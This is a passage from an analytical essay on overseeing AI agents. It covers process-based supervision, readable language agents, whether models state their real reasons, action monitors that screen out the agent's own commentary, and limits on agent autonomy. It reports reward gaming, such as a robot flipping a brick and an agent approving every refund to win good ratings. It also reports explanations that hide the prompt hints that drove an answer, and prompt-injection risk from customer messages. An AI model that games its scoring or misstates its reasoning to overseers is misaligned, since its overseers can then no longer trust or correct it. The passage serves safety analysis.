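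Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of a person who wants to know whether to take iron supplements. She could clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each one is relevant, whether it is a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased. She would then summarise the papers that pass. Another person can check each step without already knowing the answer.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer this kind of supervision. It works when nobody can observe the outcome in time, as with a forecast about the next thirty years. It also avoids rewarding a system for gaming its score. If the shop trained an agent on customers' ratings, the agent might learn to approve every refund, because customers who get refunds leave good ratings.

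The refund script fits this ideal fairly well, since each model call has a narrow job that a developer can test separately. But not every workflow is process-based. Ought concedes that optimising a whole system for a single measure soon erodes the meaning of its parts. This happened in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, where a search that rewarded correct answers produced workflows that skipped the tools they were supposed to combine. Ought also allows the system to split up the task itself, as an agent would, so a fixed script is not required.

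The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained on feedback about each step judged solutions much more reliably than one trained on feedback about only the final answer. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold in other fields, and checking a step in a proof is easier than checking a step in a negotiation with a supplier.

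#### Agents with goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents can be readable too. The agents they describe keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file and call a language model to update the plan. In one experiment, such an agent played a resident of a simulated town who wanted to win an election. It planned its day around persuading the neighbours, and anyone could read the plan.

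Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with older systems that learned their goals from a numerical reward. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick, and the robot learned to flip the brick over. A person could simply tell an agent that understands English to stack the bricks, then read its plan and correct any mistakes before it acted.

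They accept that the model itself is still hard to interpret, but so are a person's neurons, and we can still understand that person's reasons. As an illustration, they take an existing estimate of about 10% for the chance that people catastrophically lose control of human-level AI, and lower it to 1.9% or 0.05%. The lower figures depend on assumptions about how much their argument reduces each factor in the estimate, so the figures are not separate evidence for the argument.

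Yum objects that AI that is easier to control also helps people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim concerned only catastrophes from losing control. This reply answers the objection to the paper, but a shop or a government would still have to consider both misuse and loss of control.

### Whether the written steps can be trusted

A readable plan helps only if it reflects what drives the agent's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which hints in the prompts suggested particular answers, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 justified those answers without mentioning the hints. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

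The first reply does not work for an agent that reads other people's messages. A customer who writes that she expects the full $90 back has put a hint in the prompt. The model might then approve the whole amount and give a reason that sounds like shop policy.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* objects more generally that developers can make a system print out its steps but can only hope that the printed steps are all that is going on. The post mainly addresses a version in which an AI may think unobserved for hours before proposing its next action. Ought's version is less open to this objection because it tries to keep each hidden step small. The post accepts that small steps would reduce the danger, but doubts that a system limited to them could do much useful work.

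Training has also changed since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote. They argued that language agents avoid badly specified rewards because their goals are written in English. Developers now train agents with reinforcement learning, so a flaw in the scoring can influence what the model does, regardless of its instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assumed that the model has no information that its output controls an agent, and would therefore have no reason to mislead anyone. But a modern agent's prompt provides that information by listing its tools. These premises no longer hold for typical agents, although a written goal is still easier to correct than model parameters.

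One response is to judge the agent's actions instead of its explanations. Anthropic's auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the text its tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier that a dangerous command is safe, and text on a malicious web page cannot reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the comments and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. However, without them the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found an order number in a database or made it up. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a similar check on plans, in which an older, less capable model grades each plan for danger before the agent acts.

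Such monitoring may become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

#### Harmless steps that add up

Steps that are each honest and readable can still combine into something harmful, as in the example of the invoice file. Splitting a job into small steps may make the harm harder to notice, as can splitting it among a team of agents.

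Hossain and colleagues' monitor records where each file came from and compares the combined effect of the next action with the user's original instruction. The record comes from the tool calls, so it does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. In tests without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked what it detected, the share of runs in which one agent caused a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can compare actions only with stated restrictions, so it would not have helped a user who forgot to mention that the raw rows were confidential.

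Because a script's steps always run in the same order, the developer can examine in advance how they combine. If the code computes invoice totals and attaches only the file of totals to an email, the raw invoices are never sent. But a script checks each run separately unless its author makes it do more. A customer who files a $90 claim every week can pass every check in a refund script, and nobody will notice the pattern unless the code also adds up her refunds.

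### How much autonomy useful work needs

According to Anthropic's summary, Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. This position still allows agents whose actions a person can approve, correct or stop. It also fits the incidents in the previous section, where the damage depended on how much the agents could reach without anyone stepping in.

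The opposing case starts with the effort supervision requires. On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though they may differ from users who didn't adopt it. Auto mode is itself a form of supervision, so this figure supports interrupting users less often, not removing checks on the agent.

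Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a step. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but a reviewer who has not followed the whole design cannot tell it from many similar but useless questions. If the AI may only take steps that a reviewer already understands, it cannot use anything it has learned that the reviewer hasn't. The post expects this restriction to make advanced AI much less useful, but allows that it may have no such effect on the systems of its time, or may even make them more useful.

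Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Effective oversight, in its view, depends on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The data on approval support its conclusion about mandatory approval. Monitoring and intervening are easier in programming, the source of most of Anthropic's evidence, because programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it is wrong. Anthropic notes that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

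Irreversible actions are apparently rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify tool calls on its API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If developers can identify these actions reliably, they can require a person's approval for them and let the agent do most of its work uninterrupted. But an action's effects can depend on the steps before it and on details that neither the harness nor the reviewer has.
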